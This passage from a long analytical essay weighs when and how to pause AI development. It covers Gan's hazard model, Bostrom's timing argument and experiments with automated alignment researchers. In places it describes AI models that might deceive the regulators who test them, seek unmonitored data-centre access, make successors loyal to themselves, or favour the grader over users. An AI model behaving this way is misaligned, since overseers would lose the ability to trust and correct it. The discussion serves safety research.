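Reasoning models are the best evidence for Scher's view. Before they appeared, tests of existing prompts and tools would have underestimated what models could do, because the most valuable method was still missing. The plateaus in the other studies apply only to the methods tested, which were mostly simple. Still, these results are not evidence that a fixed model could do nearly all AI research. In a halt of a few months, the most likely gains are better reliability and success on somewhat longer tasks. If thousands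 of people worked on the same models for several years, another discovery as important as reasoning models would be quite possible.

### Teams of many copies

Once a model exists, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. The copies can try the same problem independently, divide it up, or check each other's work. joelbkr reports that scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, kept rising as researchers gave the agents more attempts, although the researchers had expected them to level off. In *Harness-Zero*, having a second copy of the same model guide the first raised the average from 78.1 to 81.1 percent.

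*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why adding agents to a research team eventually helps less. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many agents are available. Agents also have to combine their findings and avoid duplicating work. Copies of one model tend to share its biases, so a hundred of them may all miss the same idea. Better coordination software could ease some of these limits during a halt, since it doesn't require a new model.

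### Cheaper inference

The number of copies also depends on how much computation each one needs. Without training a new model, engineers can reduce that computation by storing numbers less precisely, handling more requests at once, and merging operations so that chips spend less time moving data.

PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek-V4 on GB300 with SGLang*, written by some of the engineers who made the improvements, reports how much cheaper a Chinese model became to run between April and June 2026. At the same speed for each user, output per chip rose fivefold, from about 2,200 tokens a second to 11,200. Part of that gain came from switching on a feature that predicts several tokens ahead, which was off for the April figure. Comparisons with the same setting in both months show gains of 2.1-fold and 2.6-fold on the same type of chip.

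These improvements came just after the model's release, when the software still had bugs and used inefficient settings. A model that engineers have been tuning for a year probably has less to gain.

Price trends across the whole industry are much steeper. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of reaching a given score on a set of benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year. That figure includes gains from better chips and from new, smaller models that match older, larger ones. *The Price of Progress* (2025) removes the effects of cheaper hardware and shrinking profit margins and finds a fall of about threefold a year. Even this includes gains from new models, so better software for a frozen model would not normally reduce costs as quickly.

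### Four times as many research agents

Suppose software improvements cut the compute needed to run a frozen model to a quarter within a year. If the company may still use the model for research, it can run four times as many agents on the same chips. Their research output will grow less than fourfold, because the agents need experiments, and the chips set aside for experiments can still run only a limited number.

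Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the trade-off with the same kind of formula that Whitfill and Wu use. Give labour and experimental compute equal weight, and set both to 1 at the start. When labour rises to 4 and experimental compute stays the same, research output becomes

(½ + ½ × 4^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ is 1 − 1/σ, where σ is again the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to the square root of 4.

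| σ | Output with four times the agents | Output with unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.3 times | no limit |
| 1 | 2 times | no limit |
| 0.83 | 1.9 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no increase | no increase |

The top and bottom rows use Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates, with the slightly negative one rounded to zero. Forethought considers values between 0.83 and 1 most likely, at which output would roughly double. In that range, the shortage of experiments matters much more after a thousandfold increase in agents than after a fourfold one.

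Forethought also argues that better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs. During a halt, this would apply mainly to experiments that run existing models, such as tests of new agent set-ups. More efficient inference could then quadruple the number of both agents and experiments, and research on elicitation could go up to four times as fast. Experiments that train models wouldn't get the same benefit.

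The calculation so far assumes that agents do all the research labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates making AI labour cheaper from increasing the share of research tasks that AI can do. Suppose agents can do half the tasks and at first supply as much labour as the human researchers. Quadrupling the number of agents would raise total research labour only 1.7-fold, using Tadepalli's value for how well progress on one task can make up for lack of progress on another. Unlimited agents would raise it about threefold, because people would still have to do the other half of the tasks.

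If experiments are also scarce and σ is 1, a 1.7-fold rise in labour increases research output by only about 30 percent. A halt on training helps keep this limit in place, since AI takes over more tasks mainly through new models. Elicitation could still weaken the limit by making agents good enough to do work that people now have to do.

### Models that the public has not seen

Companies test new models and use them internally before releasing them, and may never release some. If a government bans only further training, a company keeps its strongest unreleased model and can continue using it for research. The AI Futures Project therefore wants its proposed pause on capability improvements to cover internal models too. But a company can still use a model it has stopped improving, so rules about use matter as much as rules about training.

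A single model name can refer to more than one version. McFadyen and colleagues report that Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview to test. The later version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks. A regulator would need a list of the saved versions that exist when a halt begins. Otherwise, a company could replace a weaker version with a stronger one under the same name.

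Requiring companies to use all their compute for outside customers would end internal research with these models. However, a company would have to choose between leaving its best model idle and releasing it, perhaps before testing was complete. Under the nine-month rule for research models, by contrast, the public could use a new model before the company used it to help develop its successors. The AI Futures Project thinks this would give society more time to respond.

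During a long halt, every model would eventually become old enough to do research under that rule. The AI Futures Project also mentions a fixed capability ceiling for research models, which wouldn't expire. But as AISI's results show, a model's capability depends on how much computation it is allowed to use. A model could stay under the ceiling when tested with a small token budget, then do much better with a large one in a company's research department. The regulator would have to test models under the conditions in which companies use them, and repeat the tests as elicitation improved.

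### Withdrawing a model

A government or company can undo some AI progress by taking a model out of service. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a model that tries to make its successor loyal to it instead of to humans. The company should stop using that model until the company has good safeguards, and should decide beforehand who has the authority to withdraw it.

Withdrawing the model would force the company back to its older ones, which need more computation to do the same work and cannot do some tasks. A narrower rule could bar the model from AI research but let customers keep using it for other things. The company would lose less revenue, but auditors would again have to police the model's use.

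After either step, the company still has the code the model wrote and the results of its experiments, and engineers can apply some of the methods behind the model to other models. Unless the company deletes the weights, it can also quickly put the model back into service.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can reliably recall them. A government could order cloud companies to stop running the model, but people could keep their own copies, run them on their own hardware and keep improving them. Kim and colleagues, who did not work at OpenAI, made its GPT-OSS-20B model much more accurate on LawBench. The engineers who more than halved the cost of running DeepSeek-V4 included staff of the American chipmaker Nvidia.

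## What a month of pause is worth at different dates

A pause gives safety researchers time to catch up with what AI systems can do. The value of a month's pause depends on what they learn, how much danger still lies ahead, and how dangerous existing models are during the pause. All of these can change quickly once AI does AI research, so a pause at one date could be worth far more than the same pause a few months later.

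### A model of the takeoff period

The most detailed comparison of start dates for a pause comes from Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. The model covers the takeoff period, from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. At month 0, AI already does all of a company's software engineering, so every pause in the model counts as late.

Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1, which takes 18 months at full speed. The speed of progress is

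φ(*F*) × √(research compute)

Compute doubles every six months. The factor φ grows with capability, and by the end, the models do research ten times as fast as the starting models would on the same chips. Together these make research about 28 times as fast by month 18. Capability therefore rises slowly at first and then very fast. Only 29 percent of the rise happens by month 12 and 49 percent by month 15, so about half happens in the last three months.

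Safety research meanwhile builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−*S*). A month of research at the usual 5 percent of compute adds 0.086 to *S* and so cuts later hazard by 8.3 percent. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company also learns by studying the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety. Raising that share elevenfold, from 5 to 55 percent, makes a company learn only 2.16 times as fast (½ + ½√11).

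The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard at any moment is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed of progress] × e^(−*S*)

The state hazard, *h*, is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, and it builds up with time. The step hazard, *k*, is the danger of creating a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each gain in capability. A pause stops only the step hazard. Gan assumes that the two hazards contribute equally to the total risk when development runs at full speed.

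If *H* is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Gan's figure for full speed, a 75 percent risk, corresponds to an *H* of 1.386. The hazard starts at 0.0047 a month and reaches 1.20 a month at the end. A hazard is a rate, so it can be greater than 1. At a constant 1.20, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be about 70 percent. Three quarters of *H* comes from the last three months.

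### Where the numbers come from

These numbers are judgments, and nobody has estimated them from data. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan chose most of the rest, including the compute shares, the tenfold research speed-up and the equal split between state and step hazard.

The most important number in Gan's model is the 8.3 percent of later hazard that safety research removes each month, because it determines how much good any pause can do. Gan chose it so that a 12-month pause at month 0 would match another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that capping each company's risk could reduce the total from 75 to about 40 percent. But the AI Futures Project didn't have such a pause in mind, and it likes risk caps partly because they would slow companies down late, when the danger is greatest. If a 12-month pause at month 12 had to produce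 the same reduction, the same formulas would require safety research to remove about 12.5 percent of later hazard a month.

Gan's model can't show how much a pause would reduce risk, because its starting assumptions largely determine the answer. It is more useful for comparing dates, since the same assumptions apply to all of them.

### The value of one month

Suppose a company pauses for a month and then carries on exactly as it would have done, one month late. Let *m* be the safety knowledge it gains in that month and *A* the total hazard still ahead. The new knowledge removes a fraction of about *m* from everything ahead, so it saves *mA*. During the month the company is still exposed to its current model, at a hazard of *w*. The net saving is

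*v* = *mA* − *w*

At month 0, with the usual 5 percent of compute going to safety, *v* is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. A month's delay removes about 8 percent of the total hazard and adds almost no risk, because the model in operation is still fairly safe.

A longer pause saves less than *v* per month, because each successive month of research has less hazard left to remove. Gan shows that a pause of δ months saves *v* × (1 − e^(−*m*δ)) ÷ *m*. At the usual safety share, a 12-month pause saves as much as 7.5 months at the starting rate. A pause of any length reduces risk if *v* is positive when the pause starts, and increases risk if *v* is negative.

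The date when *v* turns negative depends on what the company does with its compute during the pause.

| Use of compute during the pause | Speed of learning | Hazard saved by a month at the start | Month when pausing stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for customers | 0.5 | 0.057 | 14.8 |
| Usual 5 percent for safety | 1 | 0.117 | 15.9 |
| Capability compute moved to safety | 2.16 | 0.255 | 16.7 |

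Between month 0 and month 15, the remaining hazard falls by about a quarter as the company gets through some of the dangerous steps. The hazard during a pause rises about 22-fold because the company has a much stronger model by then. The simplest kind of pause, in which customers get all the compute, is the first to become harmful and also the one a government could most easily impose in a hurry.

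Gan assumes the company keeps its strongest model running throughout. If the company went back to an older model, *w* would be lower and a late pause would look better.

### The same pause at different dates

The results below are for a 12-month pause in which the company moves all its capability compute to safety research. Gan reports that starting the pause at month 0 leaves a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The other results come from putting the scenario's numbers into the same formulas and are not in Gan's paper.

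| Start of pause | Hazard before | Hazard during | Hazard after | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.149 | 15% |
| Month 6 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.144 | 19% |
| Month 12 | 0.158 | 0.085 | 0.132 | 31% |
| Month 15 | 0.338 | 0.247 | 0.113 | 50% |
| Month 17 | 0.726 | 0.878 | 0.071 | 81% |
| No pause | | | | 75% |

If the company begins a year-long pause at month 12, it has already been through a hazard of 0.158. The pause adds 12 × 0.186 = 2.23 to safety knowledge, which cuts all later hazard to 10.7 percent of its original level, from 1.229 to 0.132. The hazard during the pause starts at 0.0177 a month and falls as knowledge builds up, so the year adds 0.085, the same as 4.8 months at the starting rate. The total hazard is 0.375, which is a risk of 31 percent.

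The hazard after the pause changes little with the start date. A later pause does worse mostly because of the danger the company has already been through and the danger it faces while waiting. The chance of a catastrophe by month 15 is 29 percent, and later research cannot reduce it.

Delaying the pause from month 0 to month 6 loses about 4 percentage points, while delaying it from month 12 to month 15 loses 19. Anyone tracking capability could easily underestimate the second loss, because at month 12 AI is less than a third of the way to the final milestone and there seems to be plenty of time. A regulator who planned to pause at the halfway point would pause at month 15, after that loss had occurred.

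The results also assume that the company follows its original schedule after the pause, a year late. If it uses the chips accumulated during the pause to catch up, the risk is higher. Gan finds a 20 percent risk for a similar pause that starts at month 1.5, after which the company goes back to using half its compute for capability research.

### The surgical pause

The best-known case for waiting is the argument for a "surgical pause", which *Pause For Thought* (Scott Alexander, 2023) describes in summarizing a debate among people worried about AI risk. After a group of AI scientists and business leaders called for a six-month pause, supporters of a surgical pause asked which six months it should be. They argued that safety research goes better when researchers can experiment on advanced models, so the pause should come right before someone builds dangerous AI, when the available models are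 most similar to it.

A leading company could pause without a law or a treaty, but to stay ahead it would have to keep the pause shorter than its lead. If its nearest rival is two years behind, it can pause for just under two years and still finish first. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this "burning a lead". The lead may be very short if everyone is racing. Carlsmith also argues that this time will still matter when AI systems do most of the safety research, because they will need time to do it too.

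A pause is hard to time because people may not know when dangerous AI is close or how big the lead is. According to Alexander, supporters recommend being very conservative about both. That is sensible, but it means pausing earlier and losing some of the benefit of waiting. In Gan's model, a company that believes it is at month 12 when it is at month 15 faces a 50 percent risk instead of 31 percent.

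The AI Futures Project also wants most of the delay to come late in the takeoff period. It sees a weakness in a constant limit on research compute because such a limit adds most of the extra time at low capability levels.

However, the AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start at roughly the Automated Coder milestone, which is month 0 in Gan's model. Some of its members think starting today would clearly be good in expectation, while others think it would be neutral or slightly good. One of the group's reasons for not relying on a later date is that the government might change its mind. Another is that by the time everyone agrees that AI has passed the Automated Coder milestone, it might also have passed more dangerous ones. Starting early would also set a precedent and give regulators some practice.

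Pausing too early also carries a risk. If nothing seems to depend on the pause, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

### Bostrom's case for a late, short pause

That last objection comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which makes the most developed argument for pausing late. Bostrom asks which launch date would give people alive today the most good years of life. About 170,000 people die every day the launch is delayed, and a successful superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, but launching too soon could kill everyone.

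Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once a system capable of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he deliberately leaves undefined, exists. Safety research should then speed up because researchers can test the real system, change it, and use it to help with their work. Until then, they have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. The rapid progress soon slows because researchers solve the easiest problems first.

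In Bostrom's main scenarios, safety work reduces risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI is ready, and 25 percent a year for the year after that. Over those 16 months, this work removes about 48 percent of the risk. Before AGI, Bostrom assumes a rate of 5 or 10 percent a year, so 16 months of work would remove only 6 to 13 percent.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then works out how long to wait. If AGI were ready today, the best wait would be zero at a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, 3.6 months at 5 percent, 1.3 years at 20 percent and 6.3 years at 80 percent. These waits end when the assumed rate of safety progress drops, so they depend heavily on a schedule that Bostrom made up for illustration.

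The model also allows development to be sped up before AGI. Bostrom sums up the general advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching it. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20 percent. The best plan is to reach AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of the default date. If the risk starts at 80 percent, it is better not to speed up, and to wait 2.2 years once AGI is ready.

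The lengths also depend on whose interests count. Bostrom says in a comment on the paper that, all things considered, he would not endorse considering only existing people. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Someone who also cares about future generations would probably want a longer pause, but they would still want it when it does the most to make AI safe. The argument for a late pause therefore doesn't depend much on this dispute.

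It depends much more on where the danger comes from. Safety research is less productive in Bostrom's model than in Gan's, removing about 43 percent of the risk in the first year after AGI is ready, compared with 64 percent a year in Gan's at the usual safety share. But in Bostrom's basic model, AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so developing the system or keeping it in a laboratory adds no risk. The drawbacks of waiting are ordinary mortality, at about 0.002 a month, and the delay in enjoying the benefits. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the hazard of standing still reaches 0.6 a month at the end.

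Bostrom considers a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI is near. In his scenario with AGI ready today and a 20 percent risk, doubling the death rate during the wait shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

Removing the danger of waiting from Gan's model lowers the risk of a late pause, but a pause at month 0 is still safer. With no hazard during the pause, starting at month 15 leaves a 36 percent risk, down from 50 percent, while starting at month 0 leaves 14 percent. The remaining difference in risk comes from the dangerous steps between those dates, which Bostrom's model leaves out.

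Bostrom's assumption fits a developer that can build a finished system and keep it contained until everyone is ready. It is harder to defend for a company whose models write its code and run its experiments. Long before a public launch, such a model could try to make its successor loyal to it or to get unmonitored access to the company's data centre, to take two of the AI Futures Project's examples.

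Bostrom also partly addresses the problem of not knowing when to stop. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, but researchers test it each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. They launch sooner if it keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. In one scenario, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that testing reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent and lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years. In another, testing shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. This version assumes that the system can't cheat on the tests, though, and Alexander notes that some people expect advanced AI to deceive the regulators who test it.

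### When waiting pays in Gan's model

Gan tests the case for waiting by changing two assumptions. Safety research may become more productive as models improve, for instance because AI does more of it, and some of what researchers learn from early models may not apply to later ones. Gan finds the best time to start the same 12-month safety pause if productivity triples over the takeoff period, if half of early knowledge loses its value by the end, and if both happen.

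| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best start | Risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Better research tools alone don't justify waiting, because even if research productivity triples, most of the improvement comes at the end, along with most of the danger. By month 9.2, capability has risen only 18 percent of the way to its final level, and research is about 22 percent more productive than at the start. A pause at that point is also worth about 14 percent more to the final models because the knowledge gained has less time to go out of date. Together, these two gains slightly outweigh the danger of the first nine months.

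The possible gain from waiting is small compared with the possible loss. If both of the new assumptions are right, starting at month 0 instead of month 9.2 raises the risk by 3 percentage points. If the original assumptions are right, waiting until month 9.2 raises the risk by about 9 points, from 15 to about 24 percent. A regulator who thinks the two cases are equally likely should start early. Waiting is justified only if the regulator is fairly confident both that safety research will get much better and that today's results will soon be obsolete.

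A slower takeoff strengthens the case for waiting. If the takeoff lasts 36 months and both new assumptions hold, the best time to start the pause moves to month 26.1, which leaves a risk of 25 percent instead of 31 percent. With constant productivity and no loss of knowledge, month 0 is still best.

### Keeping below a monthly limit

A regulator might also want to limit the danger in each month. Gan caps the hazard at 0.049 a month for three companies together, which is close to the AI Futures Project's 1 percent per company, and lets no capability milestone arrive more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

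At full speed, the hazard exceeds the ceiling at month 13.1. A pause that starts at month 14 cannot undo that breach, however much it reduces the danger afterwards. To keep the hazard under the ceiling, a pause must start before the breach, the model that stays in operation during the pause must be under the ceiling, and researchers must learn enough to keep development under it once work resumes.

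The 12-month safety pause at month 0 reduces the total risk to 15 percent but fails on the last point. At full speed, the hazard ends at 24 times the ceiling, and the pause divides it by only about 9. Researchers would need a 17.2-month pause to bring it down to the ceiling, which is longer than the deadline allows.

If productivity triples and half of early knowledge fades, an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months. Gan shows which start dates would let a 12-month pause meet looser ceilings.

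| Ceiling on hazard per month | Start dates that pass | Best of these | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.049 | None | – | – |
| 0.15 | Months 13.5 to 15.8 | Month 13.5 | 32% |
| 0.30 | Months 8.5 to 16.7 | Month 9.2 | 27% |
| 0.50 | Months 0 to 17.2 | Month 9.2 | 27% |

A hazard ceiling of 0.15 a month forces the pause to start later than it otherwise should, because earlier research is too unproductive, and loses too much of its value, to protect the final models. But a cautious regulator would be unlikely to choose that ceiling, since it allows a 14 percent chance of catastrophe each month.

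Under Gan's original assumptions, a company can meet the strict ceiling if it keeps doing a lot of safety research after the pause. It first devotes all its compute to safety research for a year. By then it has four times as many chips, so it can repeat its original development schedule with 12.5 percent of its compute and use the rest for safety. This plan carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and gives customers no service until month 30.

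A version that loses less customer value starts with 7.5 months of safety research, after which the company divides its compute into 21 percent for capabilities, 40 percent for safety and 39 percent for customers. Over five years, customers lose about 4 percent of the value they would have received at full speed, and the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent. This version has no margin for error, because it reaches the ceiling exactly at the end. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

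### How much depends on the assumptions

Weaker safety research makes every pause less useful, but an early pause adds less risk than a late one if the research fails. If the research achieves nothing and the company follows its original schedule after the pause, then by Gan's formula a 12-month pause at month 0 would raise the risk from 75 to about 76 percent. The same pause at month 15 would raise it from 75 to more than 86 percent.

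If research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, a year-long safety pause at its best date reduces the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 55. That is still a large benefit, but it leaves a risk of more than 50 percent. Both figures assume the company can return to its usual research share afterwards.

Gan's main results also assume that the danger ends at month 18, because top-expert-dominating AI that is still under human control might help to align its successors. If the danger continues, late safety research has more of it left to reduce. If a quarter of the full-speed hazard comes after month 18, a safety pause stops being worthwhile at about month 17.1 instead of month 16.7. If instead the final model remains as dangerous to operate as when it arrived, except as safety researchers learn to reduce the danger, a safety pause is worthwhile at any date in the takeoff period. Month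 0 remains the best time to start in both cases, provided that research stays equally productive and early knowledge keeps its value.

Many people would also reject the starting figure of 75 percent. Gan cites a forecasting group that puts the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10 percent for similarly bad outcomes. A lower figure makes the pause worth less, but it doesn't change the best date if it reduces the hazard by the same proportion throughout, because *mA* and *w* shrink together. With a 10 percent risk at full speed, the 12-month safety pause would leave a risk of about 1 percent if it started at month 0, 3 percent at month 12 and 5 percent at month 15. Starting at month 15 instead of month 0 would therefore add about 4 percentage points of risk, compared with 35 in the original scenario.

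## Using automated researchers for alignment during a pause

In Gan's model, safety knowledge accumulates month by month, whoever does the research. In a late pause, AI systems would do much of it. Developers would stop building stronger models and use their existing ones for alignment research, so safety research could advance while capabilities stayed the same. How much a late pause achieves depends largely on how well this works.

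Carlsmith says three things help developers build advanced AI safely: progress on safety itself, better evaluation of risk, and capability restraint, which covers any deliberate slowing or stopping. Restraint allows more time for the other two. Carlsmith considers human alignment researchers too few and too slow for a hard version of the problem, so a pause relying only on them would have to be very long. Automated researchers could work faster and in far greater numbers, so Carlsmith sees alignment research on real AI systems, including automated research, as the main purpose of restraint.

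The terms of the pause have to allow automated researchers enough chips to run on and models capable enough to be useful. Carlsmith also warns against imagining a single pause in which researchers solve alignment once and for all. Developers would have to show that each increase in capability was safe before making it, and the restrictions would apply again at the next level.

### Honest models first, then mass research

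The AI Futures Project worked out a sequence for this research in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, discussed the plan with Luisa Rodriguez in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The alignment work has four stages:

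1. Companies build control systems, in which independently trained AIs monitor one another and adversarial teams keep testing the defences.
2. Researchers use better data, redesigned training and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to produce AIs that match top human experts and are honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every possible situation.
3. Companies run vast numbers of these AIs on alignment research.
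4. The AIs develop systems that people can understand much more reliably, or even prove safe.

If the last stage fails, the agreement allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

Plan A depends on making AI researchers honest before using them in large numbers. It also lets capabilities rise, under limits, until the mid-2030s, and pauses only at top-expert-dominating AI. A complete halt in late 2026 would leave developers with weaker models that still depend on people for most research directions, and with little freedom to train more honest ones. Hopes for the third stage therefore don't directly apply to a pause that starts now.

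Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research. With a billion honest, human-level AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed, he finds a few years plausible, but not a few months. One reason is that a capable, misaligned model might hide its failures until it was too late to correct them. Developers might also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and redo training runs, and safer training methods may take longer. Faster thinking does little to shorten the training runs themselves. These are one forecaster's judgments, but his reasons are good, and they count against any plan that relies on one short pause.

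### What automated alignment researchers have done so far

The best-known evidence is the experiment of April 2026 in which Claude agents beat two of Anthropic's researchers on a safety problem. The task, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe in detail, imitates the problem of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A weak model with half a billion parameters judges which of two chat replies is better, and often gets it wrong. A stronger model with 4 billion parameters has to learn from those judgments. The score is

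(student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (student's result with correct labels − teacher's result)

A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes cost it nothing.

The two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing findings on a forum, reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days would have worked for about 112 hours in seven days. In a pause, though, calendar time matters more than working hours, and the agents' $18,000 cost is trivial for an AI company.

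The 0.97 is probably slightly inflated, because the agents could tune their methods to the test by submitting answers for scoring as often as they liked. Their best method still worked on new kinds of problem, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human result. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse.

The work was harder to transfer to a commercial model. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, it improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say the method they tested had scored 0.78, so the best one may not have been tested. They suspect that the small gain was partly due to a crude way of reading the model's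 preferences. Still, the agents were good at exploiting quirks of the particular data and models they worked with, and that kind of skill doesn't transfer well.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten known faults, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They invented training methods to reduce the fault in a small open model, and each attempt used about half an hour of training on one chip. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general ability. For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

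Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is. In a more informative comparison, the agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas made no difference, so a lack of human guidance doesn't seem to be what limits the agents on problems of this kind.

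The trial most similar to a late pause used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, raised the model's score on an automated audit of its behaviour to 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 percent. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit used to measure its success, so the two models may differ more than their scores do.

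These experiments need very little compute. Half an hour on a single chip is at most about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/50,000 of the limit that MIRI proposes for further training. *ReSI* (2026) has since put automated safety research into a loop where each model update must pass a fixed set of checks. If a pause allowed this kind of work, developers could probably reduce many known, measurable faults within weeks.

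Progress on other faults would be slower. Some may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each test for them also takes days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability. During a pause, alignment would no longer have to keep up with capability, but the tests would take just as long.

### Research without an answer key

In all these experiments, the agents had a score they could try to raise. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose an unusually suitable problem and that most alignment problems are much messier. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why automating work on these messier problems could be dangerous even if the AIs doing it have no hidden aims.

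Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgment is also systematically wrong. Capability research is mostly crisp, since a developer can train a model and see how it scores. In alignment research, it isn't safe to give a powerful model the chance to seize control to see whether it would, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the powerful model.

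Somebody then has to combine all this evidence into an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming, or secretly pursuing an aim of its own. Suppose each of ten studies has a 30 percent chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 6 in a million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes them all clear a scheming model, the chance is at least 10 percent. The overall conclusion can therefore be far too confident even if each study's estimate of its own uncertainty is accurate.

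Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Some mistakes will look strange to people. For example, an AI agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test.

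In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier errors. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an ether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. In alignment, researchers might discover an error only when a misaligned system is released. A pause gives them time to repeat and criticise one another's work before anyone has to rely on it, but it doesn't let them run the decisive test, which is releasing the system.

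Developers could try to train automated researchers to do better on fuzzy tasks. One approach is to train them on related problems with known answers, such as predicting the results of honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. Another, called scalable oversight, breaks a hard judgment into pieces that people can check. In a debate, for instance, two AIs argue opposite sides and a person judges the single point that decides the dispute. Bowkis and colleagues find that existing versions of scalable oversight don't deal well with pieces of evidence that share weaknesses. Both approaches require training, so developers couldn't use them during a pause that bans even light further training.

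### Models that work for the grade

Automated researchers might also care more about approval than about being right. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's work and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model can learn to do what its users want or what it thinks the grader rewards, and the two usually lead to the same behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) separates them by changing what the model believes. If researchers teach a model that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, the style it chooses shows whether it is following the grader or the users.

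Højmark and colleagues (July 2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, used contrasting beliefs of this kind to test versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run without safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader. This shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can push a model in that direction, but not how common the effect is in commercial models, which do get safety training.

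In alignment research, the grader is whoever approves the work. A model that optimizes for approval may still be a good researcher on problems where results can be scored reliably, but on other problems it would gain the most approval by writing whatever its reviewers found convincing.

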